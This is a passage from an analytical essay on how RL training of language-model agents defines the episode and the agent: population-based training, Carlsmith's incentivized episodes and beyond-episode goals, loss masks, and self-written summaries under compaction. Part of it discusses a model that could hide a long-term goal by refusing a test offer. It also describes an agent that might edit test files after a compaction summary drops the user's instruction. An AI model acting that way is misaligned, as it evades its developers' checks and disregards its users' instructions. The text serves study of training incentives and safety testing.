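However, this result depends on how the learner starts. The learner began with an invented memory of defecting after a defection, which lowered its first estimate for defecting, and it started as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always ended up defecting. So the experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning will usually cooperate.

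### Selection among whole learners

Cooperation became easier to produce when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that selects among whole learners while gradient updates continue inside each one. Many learners play at once, each in its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of rounds, called the interval, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The inner algorithm was still REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero.

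With large populations and short intervals between selections, these learners often cooperated. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a shorter interval gives the program more chances to copy it. They cooperated even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward, so selecting on longer-term reward can't be the whole explanation.

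Krueger and colleagues illustrate the other part with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the program copies it over one of the others. The copy takes over a game in which the last move was cooperation, so it also earns 1/2, while the original defector, whose last move was defection, now earns −1/2. By the third round both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to favour the cooperators. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

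To isolate the effect of optimizing over more rounds, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm as the outer loop, which adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. This is because, within a window of T rounds, more cooperation costs 1/2 in each round but brings 1 in each round after the first, for a net gain of (T − 1) − T/2. That gain is −1/2 for one round, 0 for two and +1/2 for three. With Carlsmith's larger gift of 10, cooperation would already produce a net gain in a window of two days. This calculation uses neither the learner's discount factor nor what the designers call an episode.

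The outer loop adds another candidate for the unit that training optimizes, a lineage of models. A lineage is a set of weights together with the copies and modified versions that descend from it. Gradient updates within each learner still favour defection, so if cooperation spreads, it is because cooperative lineages leave more copies. A lineage isn't a very natural candidate for the thing that acts, since only its current members make choices. But an explanation based only on the current learner and today's reward would predict the wrong behaviour.

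Krueger and colleagues broke the connection without changing the reward. Their method, context swapping, rotates the learners through the copies of the game, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and selection after every round, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning runs from settling into cooperation. A policy's long-term incentives can therefore differ depending only on whether it or another learner faces the later results of its actions.

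Selection had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the articles they were shown visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers more quickly. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, those trained with selection caused more change only if their accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping didn't help, perhaps because the reader populations became different and the best recommendations varied between copies.

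These are early results from toy experiments. The policy in the dilemma was a single number, and the simulated recommender was a small network choosing among ten types of article. The results show that the training set-up can change how far ahead a learner's behaviour is adapted, even when the reward stays the same. We can't infer from them how strong the effect is when a developer trains a large language model.

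### The episode that designers name and the one that training enforces

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. Consequences beyond that span have no causal influence on the gradients. If a training run lasts from January to July, its incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could depend on anything that happened after the run.

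When REINFORCE is used in the daily dilemma, the incentivized episode is one day, which matches the episode the designers named. With an outer loop that adds up a week of rewards, the incentivized episode is longer than that day. Carlsmith thinks the two kinds of episode often match in practice, because designers tend to reset the environment between episodes or pick units that don't obviously affect each other. But designers have to check this by examining the details of the training process, and preferably by experiment.

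One of his examples comes from ordinary language-model training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later predictions can use the results of computations made at earlier positions, so the error on a later token also sends a gradient back to those computations. The model is therefore trained to prepare for later tokens as well as the next one, although the score for each token covers only that token. Someone who called each prediction an episode and concluded that training never teaches the model to think further ahead would be wrong.

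As an example of an outer loop, Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go. The developer keeps the one that does best in the final game. This selection would create some pressure to sacrifice earlier games if doing so could improve the last one. Other loops are harder to avoid. Researchers try different learning algorithms and keep what works, and models whose tendencies help them spread may become more common over time. Carlsmith also cites Carl Shulman's suggestion that a model might come to care about something like its reproductive fitness over generations of training, a motivation that would track selection.

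Carlsmith expects the more abstract loops, such as researchers' choices among algorithms, to be so much weaker than gradient descent that they can be ignored when estimating how likely such scheming is. That seems reasonable for the StarCraft example too, since the developer chooses once among a thousand agents, while each agent is updated throughout its 100 games. Ignoring the outer loop may be less safe when selection happens often and acts directly on the weights. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop was strong enough to reverse the behaviour that the inner loop would have produced.

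### Notes left for a later attempt

Language-model agents can now leave notes for later attempts. Suppose the coding agent can write in a folder that remains after an attempt ends. Writing good notes takes some of its limited time today and makes tomorrow's attempts easier. If the developer uses GRPO and scores each attempt separately, the reward for today's attempt is fixed before the notes can help later ones. Tomorrow's update credits only the tokens written tomorrow. If all the attempts in tomorrow's group start with the same folder, the general rise in their rewards cancels out, as the effect of a shared harness does.

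So this kind of training shouldn't encourage the model to leave notes, and may slightly discourage it. That changes if the developer gives one reward for a series of attempts, or trains several models with separate folders and keeps the one that scores best at the end of the month. The task and the folder can stay the same, and the developer may still call each attempt an episode.

Some recent work deliberately lengthens the horizon. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has a model attempt the same task for several episodes. The environment resets each time, but the full record of earlier episodes stays in the context. The evaluation measures regret across the series, which is the gap between the reward the model earned and the most it could have earned. A poor first episode can therefore be worthwhile if the model learns something that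 helps in the rest. If training also rewards the series as a whole, the incentivized episode is the series. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends rewards that span episodes so that training can identify which memories are worth keeping.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) tested a memory system in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played a "lifetime" of five games in a row, carrying its memory from one game to the next. With Kimi as the model, the early games went badly, but the best score in any run rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games. A best score can only rise as an agent gets more tries, so this increase overstates the typical improvement. Still, such lifetimes create the conditions of the daily dilemma, because an agent could take fatal risks in its first game to learn something useful for the later ones.

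A model can use lessons from an earlier game without having been trained to sacrifice reward in that game for later ones. A language-model version of the test by Krueger and colleagues would let a model give up reward in one episode to gain more in a later one. Experimenters would train two copies with the same rewards, one that later reads its own notes and one whose notes always go to another model. If only the first copy learned to make the sacrifice, training would be optimizing behaviour beyond the episode designated as its unit.

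Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning research, thinks episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete at some point, though he holds this view only weakly. Persistent memory makes it more plausible, but even training without resets would limit how late a consequence can arrive and still affect an update.

### Goals that reach past the incentivized episode

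A model may care about what happens after the incentivized episode, even if nothing that happened then ever affected its training. Carlsmith describes a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. Its learned goal might be to get coins within ten minutes, or to get as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, so which one the model learns depends on something else, perhaps which is simpler for the network to represent. Evolution is a rough parallel, since it has run for only a few billion years but has produced some humans who try to influence what happens a trillion years from now.

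One reason to expect such goals is that goals usually have no time limit. A model that learns to solve the maths problem it is given may still have that goal after its five minutes are up. Another reason, Carlsmith suggests, is that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps. A limit of 100 clicks has no clear equivalent in calendar time once the model works in the real world.

However, training penalizes long-term goals when they lead the model to give up reward now. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it would score badly. Developers can test for such goals by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and can train the model against accepting. Carlsmith thinks this can work before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might refuse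 the offer to protect its long-term goal, and the test would then miss that goal.

A comment below Carlsmith's post on LessWrong objects that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. The commenter argues that we can know by definition what does the incentivizing, but not what it incentivizes. Suppose a developer could read a network's internal activity well enough to reward signs that it cares about next year. All the rewards would arrive this year, so by Carlsmith's definition training would not "directly" press the model to care about next year, even though the developer designed it to do that. Less obvious versions could arise by accident whenever good performance within the episode makes some longer-term goal more likely. The commenter proposes the name "incentivizing episode" instead.

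Carlsmith partly anticipates this. He considers a company that rewards a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges those decisions well enough, the model may get the most reward by really aiming at long-term profit, and he agrees that it is then more natural to say that training directly pushes the model towards that goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode", because the later profits themselves don't affect the gradients.

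The objection is right that a limit on which consequences reach the gradients doesn't put the same limit on the goals those gradients favour, and "incentivizing episode" would be a better name. But the limit on consequences still exists, and developers can often work it out from the training code and the schedule of updates, whereas they have to study the model to find out what goals it has. Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE experiment could only address the limit on consequences, because a policy that consists of one probability can't represent a goal about next year.

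## A search agent whose trajectory contains text it did not write

The coding agent's update covered only the 200 tokens that the model generated, although the reward depended on all 600. A search agent, which answers questions by querying a search engine, can have an even larger share of outside text in its trajectory. The model reads the whole trajectory as one continuous text, and the training code has to separate the tokens it generated from the rest.

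Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained search agents that used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. One of their test questions asks in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The search agent found the right answer, and the last column shows how training would treat each part of its trajectory:

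| Part of the trajectory | Source | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Harness | No |
| Reasoning, and a query about the fragrance | Model | Yes |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, and a query about her birthplace | Model | Yes |
| Passage naming McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning, and a query about McComb | Model | Yes |
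| Passage about McComb | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning and final answer | Model | Yes |

The model writes until it completes a query. The harness then interrupts it, fetches the three best-matching passages, adds them to the text, enclosed in two markers, and lets the model continue. The second search had already found the answer, and Jin and colleagues interpret the third as the model checking itself.

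If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a first-person message, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Jin and colleagues define their rule only for generated and retrieved tokens, so it doesn't clearly cover this message. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends training only on tokens that the policy generated, "or you reinforce text the model never chose". By that standard, the loss should exclude the message.

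### Why the passages stay out of the loss

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, here the training objective with its sign reversed. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including an encyclopedia article it is reading, so a training program can compute a loss for every token in the trajectory, whoever wrote it. To exclude text the model did not write, developers use a loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token the model generated and a 0 for each token that came from outside. The program multiplies each token's part of the loss by its number in the list, so tokens from outside add nothing to the total.

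The reason for the mask follows from the probability of a whole trajectory:

P(τ | x; θ) = Πₖ p(aₖ | Hₖ; θ) · S(dₖ | aₖ)

Here aₖ is the k-th stretch of text that the model writes, Hₖ is everything before it, and dₖ is the set of passages the search engine returns. S is the probability that the search engine returns those passages, and no S term follows the final answer. Since θ appears in p but not in S, the search engine's terms have zero gradient, like the tool output in the coding agent's trajectory. The mask therefore leaves the passages out of the computation.

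Without the mask, the program adds a term that isn't in the formula. This term is the advantage times the direction that makes the model itself more likely to write the passage. If the attempt succeeded, the model learns to imitate Wikipedia's description of the fragrance. This doesn't help it search, because the search engine returns the same passage whether or not the model can recite it.

The effect can be worse after a failure. Jin and colleagues show an agent trying to name the debut album of the band Weezer. It retrieved a passage saying that the self-titled album is often called "The Blue Album", repeated this in its reasoning, and then answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the attempt scored 0. If this happened during training and other attempts did better, an unmasked update would lower the probability the model assigns to the passage, even though the passage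 was correct. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) describes the general problem as misallocating model capacity that should go into learning when and how to search.

### What the mask changed in practice

Jin and colleagues trained models with and without the mask on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, then tested them on those datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique and Bamboogle. With the mask, Qwen2.5-7B-base answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average, against 34.3% without it, and did better on all seven datasets. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-base averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without. Without the mask, the 3B model did slightly better on Musique (5.3% against 4.9%) and Bamboogle (10.4% against 8.8%), so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is a little too strong.

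Unmasked training still helped the larger model, which scored 34.3%, well above the 27.6% that the same base model scored after reinforcement learning without search.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Jin and colleagues report one score per condition, without the spread across training runs. Their main experiments used PPO, which estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average. When they switched the 7B base model to GRPO and kept the mask, its average score fell from 43.1% to 35.0%, almost as much as when they removed the mask. *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison with LLaMA-3.2-3B and a search engine simulated by another language model. The average was 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it, and scores on Musique and Bamboogle were identical.

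Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, also warn that training on tool output may make rewards collapse, but they cite Jin and colleagues and another earlier paper for this. The available comparisons suggest that the mask helps by between one and nine points, but the derivation is a stronger reason to use it than any of these scores.

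Retrieved passages influence what the model learns even when they are left out of the loss. Jin and colleagues also varied how many passages each search returned during training, always with the mask. The 7B model averaged 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. They suspect that five passages include more irrelevant text, which may teach the model to rely less on what it retrieves.

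Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 work on training agents to use tools only when needed, also masked tool output and found a different side effect. By step 240, the model was making substantially more tool calls on questions it had answered correctly early in training with zero, one or two calls. Noisy search results had also made some of its correct answers wrong. Training had made the model more dependent on the retrieved passages, even though the mask kept it from learning to write them.

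### How much a long trajectory counts

After the mask selects the tokens, the program averages over them. The update worked out for the coding agent divided the sum over all attempts by the total number of generated tokens across those attempts. In their GRPO objective, Jin and colleagues instead divide each attempt's sum by the number of generated tokens in that attempt, then average over attempts.

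Suppose one successful attempt contains 1,000 generated tokens and another contains 100, and both have an advantage of +0.5. If the program averages over all tokens, the long attempt counts ten times as much as the short one. If it averages within each attempt first and then across attempts, the two count equally, so each token in the short attempt counts ten times as much as a token in the long one.

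In this sense, the first average treats the token as the unit and the second treats the episode as the unit, but in both cases the reward belongs to the whole attempt. The success rate J also counts each attempt once, and its gradient sums over tokens without dividing by the attempt's length. A long attempt therefore has more terms in the true gradient too, because the model made more choices in it. The per-episode average may be useful, but it doesn't optimize the success of whole episodes more faithfully than the per-token average does.

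An experiment from November 2026 suggests that the choice can matter. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct to operate simulated phone apps from screenshots. They trained one agent in the full apps and another in versions that lacked functions a task didn't need, such as the stopwatch when the task was to set an alarm. They then tested both agents on 465 episodes in the full apps. The agent trained in the pruned apps completed 56.1%, compared with 51.6% for the agent trained in the full apps. The net gain came entirely from tasks whose own training environment was the same in both versions.

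To find out why, Wang and colleagues continued training one partly trained model in four ways, using either the full or the pruned apps and either averaging over all the model's responses or weighting each episode equally. The equal weighting corrected for the number of responses in an episode, not the number of tokens. Under the ordinary average, an episode with twelve responses repeated its advantage four times as often as one with three. They then tested each model on 153 instances of tasks it had been trained on before this stage but not during it. The starting model solved 81 of them.

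| Training environment | Averaged over responses | Episodes count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Full apps | 62 | 80 |
| Pruned apps | 80 | 70 |

The pruned apps led by 11.8 percentage points under the ordinary average but trailed by 6.5 points when episodes counted equally. Changing the average shifted the gap in the same direction for all three random seeds. A developer who tried only one way of averaging could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which environment to build.

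Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in the full apps to long detours through unneeded functions. Some detours still end in success, and the ordinary average reinforces them at every step, so the model starts taking detours on other tasks too. Of the 24 instances that this version of the model could no longer solve, 21 ended in loops. When they equalized only the episodes on the 19 task types with pruned functions, the model trained in the full apps recovered from 62 to 79.

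One result doesn't fit this explanation very well. If long successes caused most of the damage, equalizing only the episodes with positive advantages should have raised the score considerably, but it rose only from 62 to 64. Equalizing only those with negative advantages raised it to 66. The average clearly mattered, but it is less clear why. Wang and colleagues also tested only one base model and one simulator.

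The choice of average thus changed which policy training produced, but not what acted during an attempt or what the grader scored, so we can't use it to determine where the agent ends.

### A policy that writes the tool's response

In the search agent, the model writes a query and something else answers it. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes this division during training. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to change a flight reservation. The same weights, given the role of the environment, then write the response the tool would return. The model reads this invented response and chooses its next action, so a whole attempt can run without an airline database.

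At the end of each attempt, a program or a language-model judge scores whether the task was completed. Everything the model wrote in either role receives that score as its reward, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward for outputs in the same role. The loss now includes the text that takes the place of a tool result.

In the earlier formula, the search engine's factor S was independent of θ, so it added nothing to the gradient. In EnvACE, the corresponding factor is the model's probability of writing the response. This depends on θ, so masking it would remove a term from the gradient.

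On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops, telecom companies and airlines, Xu and colleagues' 8B model scored 36.7% with their method and 31.2% with ordinary GRPO. A variant with separate policies for acting and for playing the environment scored 35.5%, so most of the 5.5-point gain didn't require the two roles to share weights. Xu and colleagues take the remaining 1.2 points as evidence that what the model learns while playing the environment helps it act, but the difference is small.

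EnvACE averaged 32.9% across three tool-use benchmarks. This was slightly more than EnvScaler-8B (31.9%), which learned from tool environments written as programs, and the larger AWM-14B (32.5%). Some other methods did better on individual benchmarks, and two of them reached 38.5% on τ²-Bench.

The trained model can also rehearse by running several imagined attempts, criticizing them and summarizing the lessons for one real attempt. With two rehearsals, its average on τ²-Bench and a second set of tool-use tasks rose from 36.7% to 40.9%. When the original, untrained model simulated the environment instead, the average was 36.8%, so the extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. These figures come from single runs.

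Training rewards the environment role for the success of the task, not for accurate predictions. This may be a problem, because the model could make its own work easier by inventing a free seat on a full flight. The gains on benchmarks with outside tools suggest that its inventions weren't too far from reality, although those benchmarks measure completed tasks, not how often a prediction matched the real response. The rehearsal prompt that Xu and colleagues publish also includes earlier real tool results where they exist, with an instruction to reuse one that matches, so the model doesn't always have to invent a response.

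### Whether the boundary moves with the mask

The predicted tool output is part of the agent's activity, just as a chess player's guess about the opponent's reply is part of the player's. The policy produces the prediction, and the prediction influences what the policy does next. The tool remains outside the agent. When the trained model changes a real reservation, the airline's database returns the result, whatever the model predicted. Xu and colleagues describe a rehearsed response as a prediction, not a verified fact, and recommend real execution and checking in consequential uses.

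Someone might object that this makes the boundary depend on a bookkeeping choice. Text in the tool's place has a 0 in one training program's mask and counts as the outside world, while similar text in another program has a 1 and counts as the agent's behaviour. A programmer can change a 0 to a 1 in seconds, and it would be strange if that turned part of the world into part of an agent.

The best reply is that the mask reflects what produced the tokens but doesn't determine it. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the passages still came from the search engine, and the model received a worse update. Xu and colleagues changed what generated the text, so the loss changed too. If a developer masked the search agent's reasoning and trained it only on its queries, the model would also still have written the reasoning. In ordinary pretraining, where a model learns to predict text from books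 and websites, nearly every token in the loss comes from someone else, yet nobody concludes that the people who wrote the text are part of the model.

The boundary here depends on who produced the words, not where the information came from. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but trains on the "evidence" that the model writes from them, because the model's own policy generates that text. The same reasoning includes summaries that a model writes for itself during a long task and excludes the documents in *ZeroSearch*, which a different language model wrote.

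This reply makes the division of the trajectory a matter of fact, but it doesn't settle which candidate is the agent. Jin and colleagues had already chosen to treat the search engine as part of the environment when they wrote the mask. Someone who takes the system as the agent can accept every value in the mask and still say that the system produced both the query and the passage. The mask separates tokens sampled from the weights under training from all other tokens, so it will put the boundary around the policy even in a product that relies mostly on the search engine.

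## Long tasks in which the model writes its own memory

A mask can sort a search agent's trajectory into text that the model wrote and text that it only read. On long tasks, the model both writes and reads some of the text, because it summarizes its work so far and later reads the summary in place of the work itself.

A model can take in only so much text at once, an amount called its context window. A coding agent that opens many files and runs many tests can fill the window before it has fixed the bug. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which the model writes a summary, the harness drops most of the older text, and the model continues from the summary. A good prompt may be enough for this, but *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, to do it. The prompt used for comparison is thousands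 of tokens long and produces summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needs little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries are about 1,000 tokens long. On Cursor's own benchmark, the training halved the error that compaction introduces.

### One attempt in three contexts

Suppose the coding agent gets a harder bug that takes three contexts to fix. Each new context begins with the task, the latest summary and the last two turns, which is the default layout in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

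| Context | The model's work | Tokens of work | Tokens of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code and traces the bug to a date parser | 3,000 | 800 |
| 2 | Repairs the parser and finds a second module that relied on the bug | 2,500 | 700 |
| 3 | Repairs the second module, runs the tests and stops | 2,000 | none |

The tests pass, so the attempt gets a reward of 1. If the average reward in its group is 0.5, its advantage is +0.5. The harness rewrote the start of the context twice, so the training program can't process the attempt as one continuous text and splits it at those points. It gives the same +0.5 to all 9,000 tokens the model generated across the pieces, including the 1,500 in the two summaries.

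Leaving out the tools, the probability of the whole attempt is:

p(a₁ | c₁) · p(m₁ | h₁) · p(a₂ | c₂) · p(m₂ | h₂) · p(a₃ | c₃)

Here aₖ is the model's work in context k, cₖ is the text that the context starts with, mₖ is the summary, and hₖ is everything in the context when the harness asks for the summary. Summary m₁ appears twice, first where the model writes it and again inside c₂, where the model reads it. The mask should be 1 for the first appearance and 0 for the second. A 1 in both places would also train the model to produce the summary from the task description alone, before it had opened any files.

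*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a policy gradient for runs in which the model writes its own memory, and ordinary training software can compute it. On complex search tasks, the paper's models improved further when they could write more summaries than they had in training. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what agent training optimizes as "no longer a model completion but an executing agent system," which is a description of what earns the reward rather than of what the update changes.

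One reward covers all three contexts, so a good first summary can increase the reward for the attempt that produced it, unlike the notes that the coding agent left for the next day's attempts. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode is the whole attempt.

### What training on summaries changes

Li and colleagues use PPO instead of GRPO, partly because attempts with several summaries can take much longer than others, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. They also correct for the distance between each piece and the final reward. A simple program that handles each piece separately would place that reward at the end of every piece, as if the tests had run right after the first summary. In the example, the model still had 5,200 tokens to generate at that point, so the correction shrinks the summary's advantage to account for them.

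They trained two models and tested them on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require fixing real software bugs, and on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. All scores below are success rates in percent, measured with compaction on.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
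| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries masked | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries in the loss | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

"Flash" is GLM-4.7-Flash and "Air" is the larger GLM-4.5-Air. On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from practice at working from summaries. With the summaries masked from the loss, Flash still gained 4.0 of its 5.5 points and Air 4.7 of its 6.6. On Terminal-Bench, this practice alone made almost no difference, and the gain appeared only when the loss included the summaries. It isn't obvious why the two benchmarks differ. Each score averages three evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much scores would vary if the training were repeated.

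The details of the method mattered about as much as the idea. Without the correction for distance, Air's SWE-bench score fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. When Li and colleagues stopped averaging the loss over tokens, so that attempts with more summaries counted for more, the score fell to 60.0%, its starting value.

A single final reward also reinforces omissions in the summaries of successful attempts, just as it reinforced the coding agent's detours. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After the model continues from a summary, the training program computes how probable each token of the continuation would have been if the model had seen the original history instead. The summary gets a higher reward when these probabilities are closer to those the model assigned using the summary. The update also moves the later actions towards what the model would have done with the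 full history.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a window of 32,000 tokens and compared it with the same model trained only on task success. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The search result is less certain because the trained model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across evaluation runs. Adding only the reward for summaries lowered accuracy on the search questions to 56.7%, so both parts of the method seem necessary.

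A good summary may improve the model's behaviour, not just preserve it as Jiang and colleagues assume. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to decide when to compact its context, and tested it with a window so large that it never had to. The original model rarely compacted, even when the prompt gave it rules for doing so. They therefore trained it first on 1,052 attempts in which a stronger model had corrected its decisions, and then with reinforcement learning that applied the same advantage to the decision, the summary and the later work. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after the first stage and to 39.6% after the second. Part of this gain is probably from better coding. But when the harness ignored the trained model's requests to compact, its success rate dropped, so forgetting old searches and failed ideas seems to help. The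 policy now chose when to compact, which a harness usually decides by counting tokens.

Some developers already train their products this way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying the final reward to every token the model produces in a chain of contexts. Li and colleagues report that their method is used in training GLM-5.2, an openly available model. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls that coding model the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. The phrase could mean that OpenAI rewarded the summaries themselves or only the work that follows them.

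### Whether the summary belongs to the agent

Gradient updates don't change the text of a summary, and the harness doesn't use it after the task ends. Only a habit of summarizing stays in the weights. The summary isn't tool output either, because the model wrote it and the loss includes it. Yet the model's behaviour in the third context depends heavily on the second summary. Without it, a model with the same weights might start looking for the bug again.

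That dependence is the main reason to count the summary as part of the agent. Neither the weights nor the instructions explain why the agent turned to the second module, because the plan exists only in the summary. Similarly, the frozen models that coped with changed tasks could adapt only with a record in their context of what had happened. *RECAP* adds a way to check for continuity. If the model acts on the summary much as it would have on the full history, it is natural to say that the same agent has continued. When a model summarizes its own work, as in *FrogNano* (2026), writing a good memory is one of its own abilities.

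On the opposing view, the summary is a note left in the environment, and the model that reads it is like a colleague taking over a shift. Cassano and Rush publish an example that seems to fit this view. Composer spent 170 turns trying to get the game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. Under one heading, the summary lists what remains to be done "for the next assistant". This wording is weak evidence for the view, though, because people write handover notes the same way and the model learned from text that people wrote.

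A better argument for this view is that another model can write the summaries. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the model doing the work and changed only the summarizer. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench problems with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. The summaries from Qwen3.5-27B helped nearly as much as the whole course of training. In *ReSum* (2025), a separate tool writes the summaries and training teaches the agent to work from them. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) instead trains an outside context manager and keeps the agent fixed.

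Authorship alone can't determine what is part of the agent. The model also wrote the repair to the parser, the training program gave it the same +0.5, and the repair is still there in the third context, yet nobody concludes that the repository is part of the agent. In *ECHO* (2026), the policy selects up to eight earlier turns to bring back into its context, so its memory can include tool output that it didn't write.

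The tests run on the repaired parser, not on the summary, so the summary can affect the grade only through what the model does after reading it. The same is true of the model's reasoning and of a file of private notes, even if the model saves it in the repository. A passage from a search engine also affects the grade only if the model reads it, but it comes from outside. A summary can therefore reasonably be considered the agent's memory when the agent wrote it and it affects the grade only through the agent's later behaviour. If a separate model writes the summary, it is still memory, but of a system that includes both models.

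This supports treating the system as the agent, rather than the weights or the policy, at least while a task is running. Neither the weights nor the policy contains the summary, although the policy can produce it or take it as input. Someone who identifies the agent with the policy can still say that the agent wrote itself a note, without changing the training equations.

The question also matters for safety tests. Suppose a user tells the agent during the first context to leave the test files alone, but the summary omits this. The agent may then edit those files in the second context, even though its weights and harness haven't changed. A safety test that ends before the first compaction can't detect this problem.

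### Two scores for the same weights

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large an effect memory can have. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and then remember them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra had the same weights both times.

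The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the visible notes that the model selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to compact long conversations. Astra had some control over its memory in both harnesses, but the second kept much more of its earlier reasoning. Because the harnesses differ in both retained reasoning and compaction, the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of compaction alone.

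The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's context management. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with OpenAI's context management, and Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it trained Astra with this context management. Its closest statement is about earlier models and comes from *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). OpenAI reported there that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000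 characters. OpenAI added that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarized. It would be a little surprising if the company had dropped this training for Astra, but that is an inference.

If OpenAI did train Astra this way, the contexts in the Standard harness differ from those the policy was trained on, as happened when Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields. The gap could also come from lost information, since a model that keeps only brief notes has to work out parts of the game again. Both explanations may be true, and the two scores aren't enough to tell them apart.

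A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model with compaction and another without it, then test each copy both ways. Li and colleagues did roughly this with GLM-4.5-Air. The copy trained with compaction solved 66.4% of the SWE-bench problems with compaction and 61.8% in a long window without it. The copy trained in the long window solved 64.0% there and 62.8% with compaction. Each copy did better in the setup it had trained in, but by less than five points. Compaction already helped less on these tasks before reinforcement learning, when turning it on raised the model's score by only two points.

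## A trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

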